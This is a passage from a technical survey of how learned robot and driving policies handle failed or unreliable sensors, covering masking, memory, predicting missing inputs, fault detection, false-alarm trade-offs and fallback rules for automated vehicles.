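| Hyperhot, both | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Hyperhot, image only | −0.38 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
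| Hyperhot, sound only | −0.34 | −0.22 | −0.31 | 0.04 |

In Pendulum, the direct policy did equally well with and without sound but failed with sound alone, so it had apparently learned to rely on the image. Randomly removing inputs during training barely helped, unlike on Liu's race track. MUSE coped much better with sound alone but still did far worse than with images (−3.30 versus −1.47). Vasco and colleagues say that either input fully describes the pendulum's state. If so, the gap arises because MUSE uses the sound badly.

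In Hyperhot, MUSE's score barely dropped when sound was removed, but with both inputs it scored only a third as much as the direct policy. By these averages, the direct policy is the better choice unless sound is missing in more than about 47% of games. MUSE might still be worth using in a car or robot at a much lower failure rate, since one crash can outweigh many small gains. The score for sound alone is weak evidence of success, because 0.04 is well within the variation between training runs.

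The computation needed for training can grow quickly with the number of sensors. MUSE needs 14 partial states for each full one with four sensors, and 1,022 with ten. *Geometric Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Poklukar, Vasco and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by comparing the full representation only with each single sensor's representation, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of sensors. Training pulls together representations of the same moment and pushes apart representations of different moments.

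The new method was tested on a dataset that represents each handwritten digit as an image, a pen movement, a sound recording and a label. A classifier was trained on the representation of all four inputs, then had to identify the digit from only one. It was right 93.0% of the time from sound alone, compared with 41.4% for MUSE, and 99.8% of the time from images alone, compared with 79.4%. But the method has no encoder for a partial set of sensors, such as two out of four, and a single failure more often leaves a partial set than just one working sensor.

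More fundamentally, forcing the representations to match can remove information that only one sensor provides. A camera can detect colour and a force sensor can't, so their representations can match only if both leave colour out. Lee and colleagues suggest that their distance penalty has this effect, which might explain why it lowered success with clean inputs from 99.3% to 96.7%. A correct belief should also become less certain when a sensor fails, but a penalty like the one in MUSE discourages this. Matching is safest when the sensors measure largely the same things. When they don't, a weaker penalty lets the representations keep more of what only one sensor can measure.

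### Comparing the designs

None of these studies compares all five designs on the same task, so the evidence doesn't support a ranking. For a few joint sensors, concatenation with a mask takes little compute and has worked on a real robot. For several cameras, leaving out tokens has the strongest results, though they come from simulation. The other designs make more sense when the sensors' uncertainty matters, when separate policies already exist, or when the sensors provide nearly the same information.

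| Design | Need for a mask | Cost as sensors are added | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concatenation with zero filling | High, because zeros can pass for real readings | The first shared layer grows in proportion | A missing sensor can have the same effect as a reassuring reading |
| Transformer with missing tokens left out | Needed to choose which tokens to leave out | Attention grows with the square of the number of tokens | Can be unstable in reinforcement learning with many small sensors |
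| Product of distributions | Needed to drop the right factor, though reconstruction errors can supply it | One encoder per sensor | Overconfident encoders and shared errors distort the result |
| Separate policies | Lower if the Q-values are reliable for broken inputs | One whole policy per sensor | Choosing among finished actions wastes information that only a combination of readings provides |
| Shared representation | Needed to choose which encoders to use | One encoder per sensor, but MUSE also trains on every combination | Tends to lose what only one sensor can measure |

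## Filling the gap from memory, prediction or stored examples

A designer can also rebuild the missing input and let the policy run as before. The replacement can come from a memory of earlier readings, a network that predicts the missing values, or recordings of similar situations.

Memory, prediction and stored examples do not measure the current scene. A policy with the same surviving sensors, memory and training data could in principle do at least as well without the replacement, so the reasons for reconstruction are practical. It lets a team keep using a large pretrained policy that needs every input and that they may be unable to retrain. Reconstruction is also a useful training task, because the network can learn from each missing value, while an action supplies only a few numbers.

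The main argument against filling the gap is that the policy may treat a guess as a measurement. A driving policy can slow the car when a mask marks a camera as dead, but not if the missing image is replaced with a plausible picture of an empty road, because nothing in its input then indicates a failure. Learned imputation also performed worse than masked training on Walker and Cassie, which is evidence against it at least for lasting failures of joint sensors.

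### Carrying earlier readings across a gap

A recurrent network stores its memory as a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates at every step. In one simple type, the linear recurrent unit, the update multiplies each stored number by a learned factor below 1 and then adds the new input. After 20 steps, about 12% of a reading's contribution is left if the factor is 0.9, and 98% if it is 0.999. A transformer policy usually keeps a window of recent observations and applies attention to all of them at each step, so an old reading stays intact until it leaves the window.

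Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, ran an early test of such memory. They trained two networks to play Atari games from screen images and hid each screen with probability 0.5. One network received the last ten screens together. The other received one screen at a time and had a recurrent layer trained over ten steps, so both had the same history to learn from.

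In flickering Pong, the recurrent network scored 12.1 and the network with stacked screens scored −9.9, on a scale from −21 to 21. Pong was an exception, as recurrence gave no systematic advantage across ten flickering games. In Beam Rider, the network with stacked screens scored almost three times as much as the recurrent one. Recurrence was more useful when the flickering began only after training. Both networks then scored lower than on complete screens, but the recurrent one kept more of its score at every level of flickering.

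The gaps in this test were short. If each screen has an independent 50% chance of being blank, a blank spell lasts two screens on average, and all ten screens in a window are blank only once in 1,024 cases. *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2017) added the network's past actions to its memory. The belief update also requires those actions, because the paddle's position during a blank spell depends on the moves made since it was last visible.

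### A walking robot with an unreliable terrain map

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) addresses sensor data that keeps arriving but is often wrong. The four-legged robot ANYmal builds a height map of the ground from lidar or depth cameras, and its policy reads 52 heights around each foot. A reflective metal floor can appear on the map as a trench, and soft vegetation can appear as solid ground. The joint sensors don't have these faults, but they detect a step only when a leg touches it.

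Miki and colleagues first trained a teacher policy in simulation, giving it exact terrain heights, friction and contact forces. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher using only the robot's body readings and a corrupted terrain map. The map had ordinary noise in 60% of training episodes and large offsets at each foot in 30%. In the other 10%, the noise was strong enough to simulate having no terrain information. Each condition lasted for a whole episode, so the student practised walking for long periods without usable terrain information.

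The student combines its inputs in three steps:

$$b'_t,\,h_{t+1}=\mathrm{RNN}(o^p_t,\,l^e_t,\,h_t),\qquad \alpha_t=\sigma\big(g_a(b'_t)\big),\qquad b_t=g_b(b'_t)+\alpha_t\odot l^e_t$$

The recurrent network takes the body readings *o^p*, the map's features *l^e* and the memory *h*, and produces a provisional summary *b′*. A small network *g_a* then uses *b′* to compute a gate α, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each map feature. A value near 1 lets the feature through, while a value near 0 blocks it and leaves the robot with *g_b(b′)*, a term computed from the summary. Miki and colleagues call the result *b* a belief state, although it is a list of features and not a probability distribution. During training, a decoder also had to reconstruct the true terrain from *b*, which pushed the network to keep terrain information in memory.

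The policy has no availability mask. Where the map has no data, the software fills in random heights, similar to the useless maps from training. The network therefore has to recognise a bad map from its noise and from its mismatch with the leg sensor readings.

In one test, the robot stepped onto a foam block that the sensors registered as solid. The decoded terrain estimate started at the top of the block, fell soon after contact, and stayed low after the foot had lifted. With a transparent acrylic block, the estimate rose from flat ground to a step. Miki and colleagues then covered the sensors completely and sent the robot up and down two stairs. It hit the first riser, revised its estimate and climbed. On the way down, it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance.

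Training probably can't prevent the hard landing, because only the covered sensors could have located the drop in advance. The learned memory and gate enabled the recovery afterwards. Miki and colleagues give no success rate for the covered-sensor test, but in their field tests ANYmal completed a 2.2 km mountain hike without falling. With its sensors working, it reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while an earlier controller without terrain sensing began to fail at 20 cm. The two controllers differ in other ways, so the earlier one is only a rough substitute for a specialist.

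This approach is weakest where the robot cannot see the ground. At a narrow cliff, the edge hides the ground below, leaving a gap in the map that the policy fills with a continuous surface. Miki and colleagues warn that the robot might step off and fall. They suggest estimating uncertainty explicitly, so that the robot could probe doubtful ground with a foot. *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (2023) applied the same kind of encoder to a two-legged robot.

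### Memory under random sensor failures

Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, compared several kinds of memory on four simulated walking and running tasks. In their failure model, each sensor switches at random between working and failed, and so does each group of sensors, as if the group shared a cable or power supply. A reading arrives only if both the sensor and its group are working. In the experiments, a working sensor failed with probability 1% at each step and a working group with probability 55%. Both recovered with probability 90%. The share of readings that arrive is then

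$$\frac{0.90}{0.01+0.90}\times\frac{0.90}{0.55+0.90}\approx 0.61$$

The software set failed readings to zero and added a mask. All the policies learned with PPO for a million steps, with eight random seeds. With every sensor working, a plain network without memory often did best. Under failures, a transformer had the highest median returns, ahead of the plain networks, recurrent networks and state-space networks (close relatives of recurrent ones, such as the linear recurrent unit). Vogt-Lowell and colleagues plotted the returns but did not tabulate them, so the exact size of the transformer's advantage is hard to state. They attribute the advantage to its direct access to whichever past readings are present, whereas a recurrent network has to preserve them through every update. Another transformer, UniTS, did poorly throughout, perhaps because it mostly processes each variable separately.

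The failures in these settings are very brief, although Vogt-Lowell and colleagues describe them as persistent. A failed group has a 90% chance of working again at the next step, so the average outage lasts about 1.1 steps, compared with about 1.6 steps for independent losses at the same overall rate. When a reading is missing, the previous one is available almost nine times in ten. The experiment is therefore good evidence that memory helps across frequent, very short gaps, but it provides little evidence about a sensor that fails for a full second. The policies also trained and ran under the same failure process, so the experiment did not test them on unfamiliar outages.

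*MEMBOT* (2025) also adds a memory for intermittent sensing, and notes that earlier work rarely modelled outages that persist over time. Short gaps may be easy to handle even without special training. In the drone experiments in *Learning to Fly* (2026), intermittent loss of vision had little effect on either learned or classical controllers, while visual noise lowered their rewards by 25 to 39%.

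Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also prove a bound on how much return sensor failures can cost. For the average loss, it is

$$\mu_S\;\le\;\frac{L_Q\,L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\sum_i(1-\pi_i)\,h_i$$

Here *π_i* is the share of time that sensor *i* works, *h_i* is the average size of its reading, and γ is the discount factor. *L_π* limits how much the policy's action can change when a reading changes, and *L_Q* limits how much the expected return can change with the action. The upper bound on the loss is therefore smaller for a policy whose action changes less with each reading. The formula doesn't include the length of outages, which is reasonable because the policy it describes has no memory and so gains nothing from a recent reading.

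The full theorem adds a margin that holds with a chosen probability. The margin depends on the mixing time τ, roughly the number of steps before the robot's state and the pattern of failures no longer depend on how they started. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.99 and a confidence of 95%, the margin is about 24 times the largest possible one-step loss if τ is 1. By the time τ reaches 9, the margin has reached 100 times that loss, which is the maximum possible total loss, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. A walking robot's state probably takes longer than nine steps to mix.

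The proof also assumes that failures are independent of the robot's state. Dust that blocks a lidar breaks this assumption. Strictly speaking, any lasting outage does too, because the robot acts differently during it and ends up in different states. The theorem covers a policy that reacts only to the current readings, so it doesn't explain why the transformer did better.

After a permanent failure, earlier readings eventually become useless, and the policy has to change. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) keeps training a group of recurrent networks while they operate. When a sensor reading shifted, as a hard knock to a joint might cause, none of the policies could move without further training. With further training, the policies originally trained with sensors visible 50% or 70% of the time returned close to their original performance.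 When a sensor failed completely, the policy trained with 50% visibility recovered only partly.

### Predicting the missing values

A separate network can predict the missing stream from that stream's past readings, from other sensors, or from both. It may predict a single joint angle or a whole image. The manipulation system MINT, for example, predicts images to replace lost camera views. Such networks often learn by minimising the squared error between the prediction and the true reading, which leads them to predict the average of the possible readings.

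Suppose a car's camera fails just as an obstacle appears on a two-lane road, and the obstacle is equally likely to be in either lane. The predictor has to give each lane a value from 0 (clear) to 1 (blocked). If it picks a lane at random, it is right about both lanes half the time and wrong about both otherwise, so its average squared error is 0.5 per lane. If it answers 0.5 for both, the error is only 0.25, so training favours this answer. A planner that treats a lane as blocked only above 0.6 will then treat both lanes as clear. If the predictor gives a position instead, the average puts the obstacle on the line between the lanes, even though it is in one lane or the other.

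The best action depends on the possibilities separately:

$$\arg\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(o,a)\big]\;\neq\;\arg\max_a\,Q\big(\mathbb{E}[o],a\big)\quad\text{in general}$$

The left side averages the returns over the possible readings *o*, while the right side averages the readings first. If a crash carries a penalty of 100 and braking a penalty of 2, driving on in either lane has an expected penalty of 50, so the car should brake. On the right side, the averaged road looks clear, so the car keeps going. Reinforcement learning with the camera removed trains a policy towards the left side directly, without reconstructing any image. A predictor can also approximate the left side if it produces many possible scenes and the planner picks the action with the best average return across them. A single random scene isn't enough, because half the time the car would avoid the imagined obstacle and hit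 the real one.

The average is sometimes a good input. A classical result in control theory is that, for a linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the best controller acts on the mean exactly as it would on the true state. A joint angle a few milliseconds after its encoder fails is close to this case, because it has one likely value and the policy responds roughly linearly near that value.

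Even then, errors can build up once the policy acts on its own predictions. Uncertainty grows during an outage even with a perfect predictor, but an imperfect one also introduces errors that no measurement corrects. For example, suppose a steady crosswind pushes a car 5 cm to the right at each step, and the controller steers back by half of the measured offset. While the camera works, the car settles 10 cm to the right of the lane's centre, where the two effects balance. If the camera then fails and is replaced by a predictor that accounts for the steering but not the wind, the estimated offset halves at every step, and the controller steers less and less. After 20 steps, the estimate is practically zero and the car is a metre off centre.

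The predicted readings look better than the real ones ever did, so a monitor that checks only whether readings are plausible would not detect a problem. On a more complicated machine such as Cassie, the drift can also lead to unfamiliar positions, where the predictions get even worse.

### Features that several cameras share

A robot with overlapping cameras may not need to predict the missing data if the working cameras already supply the important features. *DisDP* (Vanjani, Mattes and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in an imitation policy. Each camera has an encoder that splits its features into a shared part, for what other cameras also show, and a private part, for what only that camera shows. If a camera fails, its private part is lost, but the other cameras should still provide the shared part. *Multi-view Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras* (2024) used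 the same split earlier in reinforcement learning.

The training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{diffusion}}+\lambda_1\,(L_{\text{shared}}+L_{\text{private}})+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle v,u\rangle^2\big]$$

The first term trains a diffusion policy to produce the demonstrated actions. *L_shared* pulls together the shared features of different cameras at the same moment and pushes apart those from different moments. *L_private* pulls together one camera's private features at different moments and pushes them away from other cameras' private features. The last term penalises overlap between the shared and private features.

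Features that identify the camera and never change would give a very low private loss but would be useless for control. Only the action loss trains the private part to include details that change, such as the gap between a gripper and a handle.

DisDP is trained with every camera present. At test time, a black image replaces the lost camera's view, so the policy receives unfamiliar features alongside those from the working cameras. On the Colosseum benchmark with four cameras, DisDP succeeded in 89.6% of trials with every camera working, 63.2% without the right view and 42.0% without the wrist view. The same diffusion policy without the split scored 70.9%, 19.6% and 29.2% under these conditions. Losing the front view reduced DisDP's success rate to 6.0%. The front camera may have been the only one that showed what the tasks needed, or the black image may have disrupted the policy's use of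 the other views. Testing a policy trained without the front camera would help show which explanation is right.

Vanjani, Mattes and colleagues also trained the ordinary diffusion policy with 10% random camera removal. Its success rate with all cameras fell from 70.9% to 43.5%, and it also did worse after most single-camera losses. They conclude that simple removal destroys information the task needs. The drop is surprisingly large for such a low removal rate, and Peri and colleagues got good results from random removal with a network that leaves out missing tokens. The result may therefore depend on how this policy handles a blank input.

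### Rebuilding a camera from stored demonstrations

RL4IL, the method in *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (Ismkhan and Bouchahcia, 2026), fills the gap from a library of recorded demonstrations. It describes each demonstration by three lists of 512 numbers, one each for a fixed camera, a wrist camera and the written instruction. The lists come from CLIP, a pretrained network that RL4IL uses without further training. Each camera's list is the average of the features from eight frames spread over the demonstration.

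If a camera is dead when a new task begins, RL4IL works as follows:

1. It searches the library for demonstrations that match the surviving camera and the instruction.
2. A small network, trained by reinforcement learning, ranks these candidates by how well their stored features are likely to match the missing ones.
3. An attention layer blends the missing camera's features from the 32 best candidates, and a further network refines the blend.
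4. With the description now complete, RL4IL searches again, and a second ranking network and attention layer find the most relevant demonstration.
5. The robot replays the recorded actions from start to finish.

The blending in step 3 minimises squared error, so it produces an average and has the problem described above. The damage is limited because the blended features only influence which recording the robot replays, and every recording is a real sequence of actions.

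Ismkhan and Bouchahcia tested RL4IL on three groups of ten simulated tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The table gives success rates, and the column for both cameras comes from *DisDP*.

| Tasks and lost camera | DisDP, both cameras | DisDP, one lost | Diffusion policy trained with dropout, one lost | RL4IL, one lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal, fixed camera | 0.680 | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.700 |
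| Goal, wrist camera | 0.680 | 0.200 | 0.004 | 0.705 |
| Object, fixed camera | 0.816 | 0.295 | 0.004 | 0.733 |
| Object, wrist camera | 0.816 | 0.226 | 0.000 | 0.677 |
| Spatial, fixed camera | 0.701 | 0.144 | 0.023 | 0.540 |
| Spatial, wrist camera | 0.701 | 0.112 | 0.023 | 0.441 |

RL4IL succeeded in 44 to 73% of trials, while DisDP never exceeded 29.5% and the policy trained with dropout never exceeded 4%. The comparison is slightly uneven. The scores for the other methods match the earlier paper's to the third decimal, so Ismkhan and Bouchahcia probably copied them rather than rerunning the methods. DisDP trained on 60% of the demonstrations, whereas RL4IL seems to have held back only 15%. RL4IL's scores also vary by about ±0.2. With 250 trials per seed, chance alone would give about ±0.03, so the rest probably reflects differences between tasks or training runs. The gaps in the table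 are still large enough that a real difference is likely.

The difference is harder to interpret because RL4IL never reacts to changes in the scene. It uses the first observation to choose a recording, then replays it without using the cameras, so losing one halfway through would change nothing. Sensor faults also didn't affect the open-loop oscillators in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, but external pushes did. If someone nudged a bowl after RL4IL had started, the gripper would close where the bowl was in the recording.

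Replay can therefore work well on LIBERO. On the Goal tasks, it did slightly better with one dead camera than DisDP did with both cameras working. RL4IL beat every other method after only one pass through its training data, which suggests that retrieval and replay account for most of its success and the learned ranking for less. Much of the retrieval may depend on the instruction alone, which was always available and identifies the task. Replaying a random demonstration of the right task, with no camera input, would help test this. Ismkhan and Bouchahcia give no score for RL4IL with both cameras, so we can't tell how much losing one affected its performance.

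Since replay succeeded in 70% of Goal trials without the fixed camera, the instruction and one opening view from the wrist must usually have been enough for those tasks. DisDP scored 0.4% with the same camera missing, so most of its drop came from using the remaining inputs badly.

### Choosing between filling and acting without

The first comparison to make is between the length of the outage and how long the missing stream stays predictable. An arm that loses a few camera frames above a still table can rely on memory, and the gap may have little effect. Cassie's joint angles were predictable for five to ten steps. For outages much longer than the stream stays predictable, the policy needs training with the sensor absent, as Miki and colleagues' student policy had in a tenth of its episodes.

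Predictability also depends on which data are missing. A single prediction works when the likely values are close together. When they fall into separate groups, as when an obstacle could be in either of two lanes, the planner needs a prediction for each group, or the policy should treat the stream as missing. A stored demonstration is a reasonable substitute only if the scene will not change while the robot replays it.

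A guess is much safer if a working sensor can show when it is wrong. ANYmal's feet corrected its map at every step. The car in the crosswind had no such correction, but a sensor that measured sideways motion would have exposed the error within a few steps. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026) uses a related check in simulated driving, where a network predicts the next readings and the system rejects inputs that differ too much from the prediction. The same comparison can test a reconstruction if the network also predicts the surviving sensors' readings, since growing errors in those predictions suggest that the reconstruction is wrong. Without such a check, the mask should still mark the stream as missing when the policy receives a guess, so that the policy can learn to act more cautiously.

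## Noticing the failure and deciding whether to carry on

Rebuilding or masking an input helps only if the system detects that the sensor has failed. Many robust policies have been tested without this detection step. Peri and colleagues gave Cassie's policy a correct mask, and Liu and colleagues treated the sensor failures on their race track as already detected. Real faults are often silent, and a silent fault can disable a robot.

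*When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) describes a pretrained walking policy on the four-legged robot Go2. When the gyroscope's yaw reading, which measures how fast the robot is turning, had a constant error of 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) per second, the robot failed to walk in all 16 episodes. A gyroscope with this fault still delivers every reading on time, and a robot that really was turning would produce similar values.

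### Signals that a sensor has failed

The simplest check is whether data arrive on time. A camera running at 25 frames a second should deliver a frame every 40 milliseconds, so software can report a loss after three missing frames, or 120 milliseconds. This check fails if a frozen driver puts a fresh time stamp on an old frame. Comparing the pixels of successive frames usually catches that fault, because electronic noise makes a working camera's images differ slightly even when nothing in view moves.

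Slow drift is harder to detect. Suppose an arm's shoulder encoder drifts by 0.1 degrees a second. A check for sudden jumps will miss it, and every angle stays within the joint's normal range. But if the gripper is 60 cm from the shoulder, each degree of error shifts its calculated position by about 1 cm. If a camera locates the gripper to within 2 cm, the mismatch becomes detectable after about 19 seconds. The mismatch doesn't show whether the encoder or the camera is wrong, since a camera knocked out of position could produce the same one. Identifying the faulty sensor requires a third measurement that doesn't share a cause of failure with the other two.

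A system can also monitor the policy's actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which measures how much a policy's distribution over actions changes from one moment to the next and treats large changes as a sign of erratic behaviour. This test could miss a frozen camera, because an unchanging image may well produce steady actions. Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress, which could catch the fault if that model has a working camera. Sentinel aims to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them, and has no formal guarantee of doing so.

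| Signal | Good at detecting | Likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing or old time stamps | Cut cables, late packets | Old frames with new time stamps |
| Exactly repeated readings | Frozen drivers | Drift, dirt, a shifted mounting |
| Disagreement between sensors | Drift, a shifted mounting | Faults that affect both sensors alike |
| Surprise of a predictive model | Sudden noise or glare | Slow drift, a frozen view of a still scene |
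| Uncertain or erratic actions | Inputs that confuse the policy | Inputs that make it confidently wrong |

Finding the faulty sensor is harder when the policy is a closed product whose internals can't be inspected. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* uses a simpler surrogate model of the policy for this. The surrogate separates the regular rhythm of walking from the corrections that depend on sensor readings, then ranks the sensors by how abnormal their contributions are. The original policy still produces every action. A real disturbance, such as a shove, can also cause an abnormal contribution, so a high rank does not prove that a sensor is faulty.

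### Why most alarms can be false

Faults are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a car's camera is unusable for ten seconds in every 28 hours of driving, or about one second in 10,000. A monitor checks the camera once a second and raises an alarm in 99% of the bad seconds (the hit rate) and 1% of the good ones (the false-alarm rate). Over those 28 hours, it raises about 10 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones.

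A million seconds of driving then contain 100 bad seconds, of which the monitor flags 99. They also contain 999,900 good seconds, of which it flags 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or just under 1%. In general, with fault rate *f*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *q*,

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{f\,h}{f\,h+(1-f)\,q}$$

A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more faults. The rates in this table are invented to show the pattern:

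| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 36 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 3.6 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.36 | 53% |
| 0.001% | 70% | 0.04 | 12% |

It can still make sense to act on an alarm that is probably false. If there is a 1% chance that the fault is real, a precaution that fully prevents the harm is worthwhile when the harm would be more than about 100 times as bad as the precaution. That might justify easing off the accelerator, but not stopping on a motorway 36 times an hour. A driver who hears 36 false warnings an hour will also soon ignore them.

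Waiting for three alarms in a row reduces the probability of a false alarm to one in a million if the errors are independent. It also adds two seconds of delay, or 60 metres of travel at 30 metres a second. But the errors often aren't independent, because low sun that causes a false alarm now will probably cause another a second later.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) measured a similar trade-off using unfamiliar observations and high uncertainty in the policy's actions as warning signs. Requiring both signs before raising an alarm greatly reduced false alarms and still predicted 91% of failures. Accepting either sign gave faster warnings and caught more failures, which the researchers suggest may be preferable where a failure could injure someone or break expensive equipment. The 91% covers task failures from any cause, so it isn't a detection rate for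 broken sensors.

### Rejecting sensors by surprise

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, published in December 2025, uses prediction to decide which sensors to trust. Its main experiments use DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system with a world model, which is a network that learns to predict how the agent's situation will develop. At each step, the model uses its memory *h* to predict a compact description *z* of the current situation. It then computes *z* again using the new sensor readings *x*. Surprise is the difference between the two resulting distributions:

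$$S_t=\mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\;\|\;p(z_t\mid h_t)\,\big]$$

If both were normal distributions with a variance of 1, readings that moved the mean by 0.5 would give a surprise of 0.125, and readings that moved it by 3 would give 4.5. In the experiments, surprise rose with the amount of noise added to the sensors. The algorithm uses it as follows:

1. For each sensor, set all the others to zero and compute the surprise.
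2. Rank the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Return to the full set and zero the most surprising sensor, then the next one as well, and so on, computing the surprise each time.
4. Choose the action from whichever of these candidate states had the lowest surprise.

With seven sensors, the shortcut takes about 14 evaluations, while trying every non-empty combination would take 127. In CARLA, it performed about as well as trying them all. A missing sensor also counts as surprising input if the model was always trained with it, so the researchers used sensor dropout in training.

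The researchers tested the method on three driving tasks in CARLA: a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road. They corrupted up to five sensors with random noise, glare, jitter or delay, without telling the agent which ones. As more sensors failed, the ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below, while the agent that rejected sensors with surprising readings lost much less. They also tested a masked encoder based on Peri and colleagues' work, which cannot decide which sensors to mask. It was still sensitive to glare and delay, so training with missing sensors did not remove the need to detect bad ones.

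In Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks, the agent had three overlapping camera views. Rejecting surprising views gave the most consistent performance under noise, jitter, glare and blocked images. This method's ratio of task score to penalty for unsafe events was competitive with those of the other methods.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because at least one sensor always stayed clean. In CARLA, four of the seven possible inputs were top-down maps drawn from the simulator's own data. A real car has no such map of the surrounding traffic, and a single clean one may contain most of what a driver needs.

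Because the algorithm chooses the least surprising input, it may also discard the only sensor that detects a sudden hazard. If only the camera detects a child running into the road, for example, the camera becomes the most surprising sensor. Delayed frames are difficult for the opposite reason. They may not be surprising enough to discard, because an old frame can agree quite well with a prediction made from old frames. Performance fell almost steadily on all three driving tasks as the delay increased.

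An agent with a single sensor can't switch to another, so the researchers let it reject the whole observation and act on the world model's prediction instead. The main version rejects an image when the model's error in reconstructing it is more than five standard deviations from the normal average. They also compared two other tests, surprise and a classifier trained to recognise random noise, on the four-lane road with 75% of images corrupted. On random noise, the classifier scored 572 and surprise scored 242. On glare, which the classifier had never been trained on, it scored −578 and surprise scored 100. The scores varied a lot between runs, but it is plausible that a detector trained on a known fault does better on that fault and can be much worse on others.

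### The moment of switching

Once a monitor rejects a sensor, the policy receives a different set of inputs, and its action can jump. A designer can measure the jump from recordings made with every sensor working. At each recorded moment, the policy computes one action with the full mask *m* and another with the sensor removed, *m′*:

$$J=\frac{\|\pi(o,m')-\pi(o,m)\|}{\text{typical change between steps}}$$

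If steering normally changes by 0.5 degrees per step and removing the camera moves it from 4 degrees left to 2 degrees right, *J* is 6 / 0.5 = 12. For a policy with memory, the runs with and without the camera should start from the same memory and last several steps, since the difference between them may grow.

Training can reduce the jump. Liu and colleagues did this with an auxiliary loss on the race track, and Shikada and colleagues did it with targeted removal on a two-armed robot. A controller can also limit how fast the command changes. With a limit of 1 degree per step at ten steps a second, the 6-degree change takes 0.6 seconds, and a car at 20 metres a second travels 12 metres in that time. The limit delays a correct response as much as a wrong one, so it shouldn't apply to emergency braking.

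A monitor near its threshold can also switch a sensor off and on repeatedly, causing a jump each time. A common remedy is to make the sensor harder to restore than to reject, for example by rejecting it after three bad frames and restoring it only after twenty good ones. A healthy sensor then stays off a little longer than necessary.

The policy's memory also has to remain usable through the switch. When the single-sensor agent in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* rejects an image, it keeps its last valid memory and continues from there using predictions. These predictions gradually drift from the true situation, so the agent realigns its memory with the next image it accepts.

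### Continuing, slowing down, handing over or stopping

After a sensor is confirmed lost, continuing as normal is reasonable only if tests have shown that the policy performs nearly as well without it. Even then, the machine may no longer be protected against a second failure, which is a good reason to finish the current job but not start another.

Continuing with limits suits a loss that shortens the sensing range. A car needs to be able to stop within the distance it can observe. With speed *v*, reaction time *t*, braking deceleration *b* and sensing range *d*, this requires

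$$v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2b}\;\le\;d$$

A vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within a sensing range of 100 metres from about 114 km/h. If the range falls to 40 metres, the maximum safe speed drops to 69 km/h, and at 15 metres it drops to 39 km/h. Driving at 39 km/h on a fast motorway is itself dangerous, so slowing down is the cautious choice only up to a point.

A person can take over control only if they are paying attention and have time to understand the situation. At 30 metres a second, a vehicle travels 150 metres during a five-second warning. The handover should therefore start while the policy can still drive for several more seconds, which requires detecting the failure early.

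Stopping is a control task because the machine has to keep acting until it is at rest somewhere safe. A two-legged robot such as Cassie topples if its motors switch off, and an arm may drop what it is carrying. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking gently at 3 m/s² takes ten seconds and 150 metres to stop. It has to stay in its lane during that time, but without position readings it can drift out within a second or two, as in the earlier lane-keeping example. To reach the hard shoulder, the car also has to check the lane beside it, and the sensor it needs for that may be the one that has just failed.

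A car that has stopped may still be in danger. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Tesla Model 3s that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both drivers died. Driver assistance was verified as engaged in both cases. Tesla redacted the crash narratives, so there is no public evidence that a sensor fault caused either stop.

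### What the rules require

Regulators use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't safely continue its trip. The new UN rules use "mitigated risk condition" for much the same idea. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance on the rules, the rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how. Under the guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The possible outcomes listed are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

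The UN's vehicle standards forum approved these rules in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The version used for approving vehicles, draft Regulation 185, isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, and on monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This leaves the manufacturer with much of the burden of showing that its responses to sensor loss work. A June 2026 proposal for the parallel global regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), covers how manufacturers describe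 those responses, such as redundancy, fallback operation or removing automated functions.

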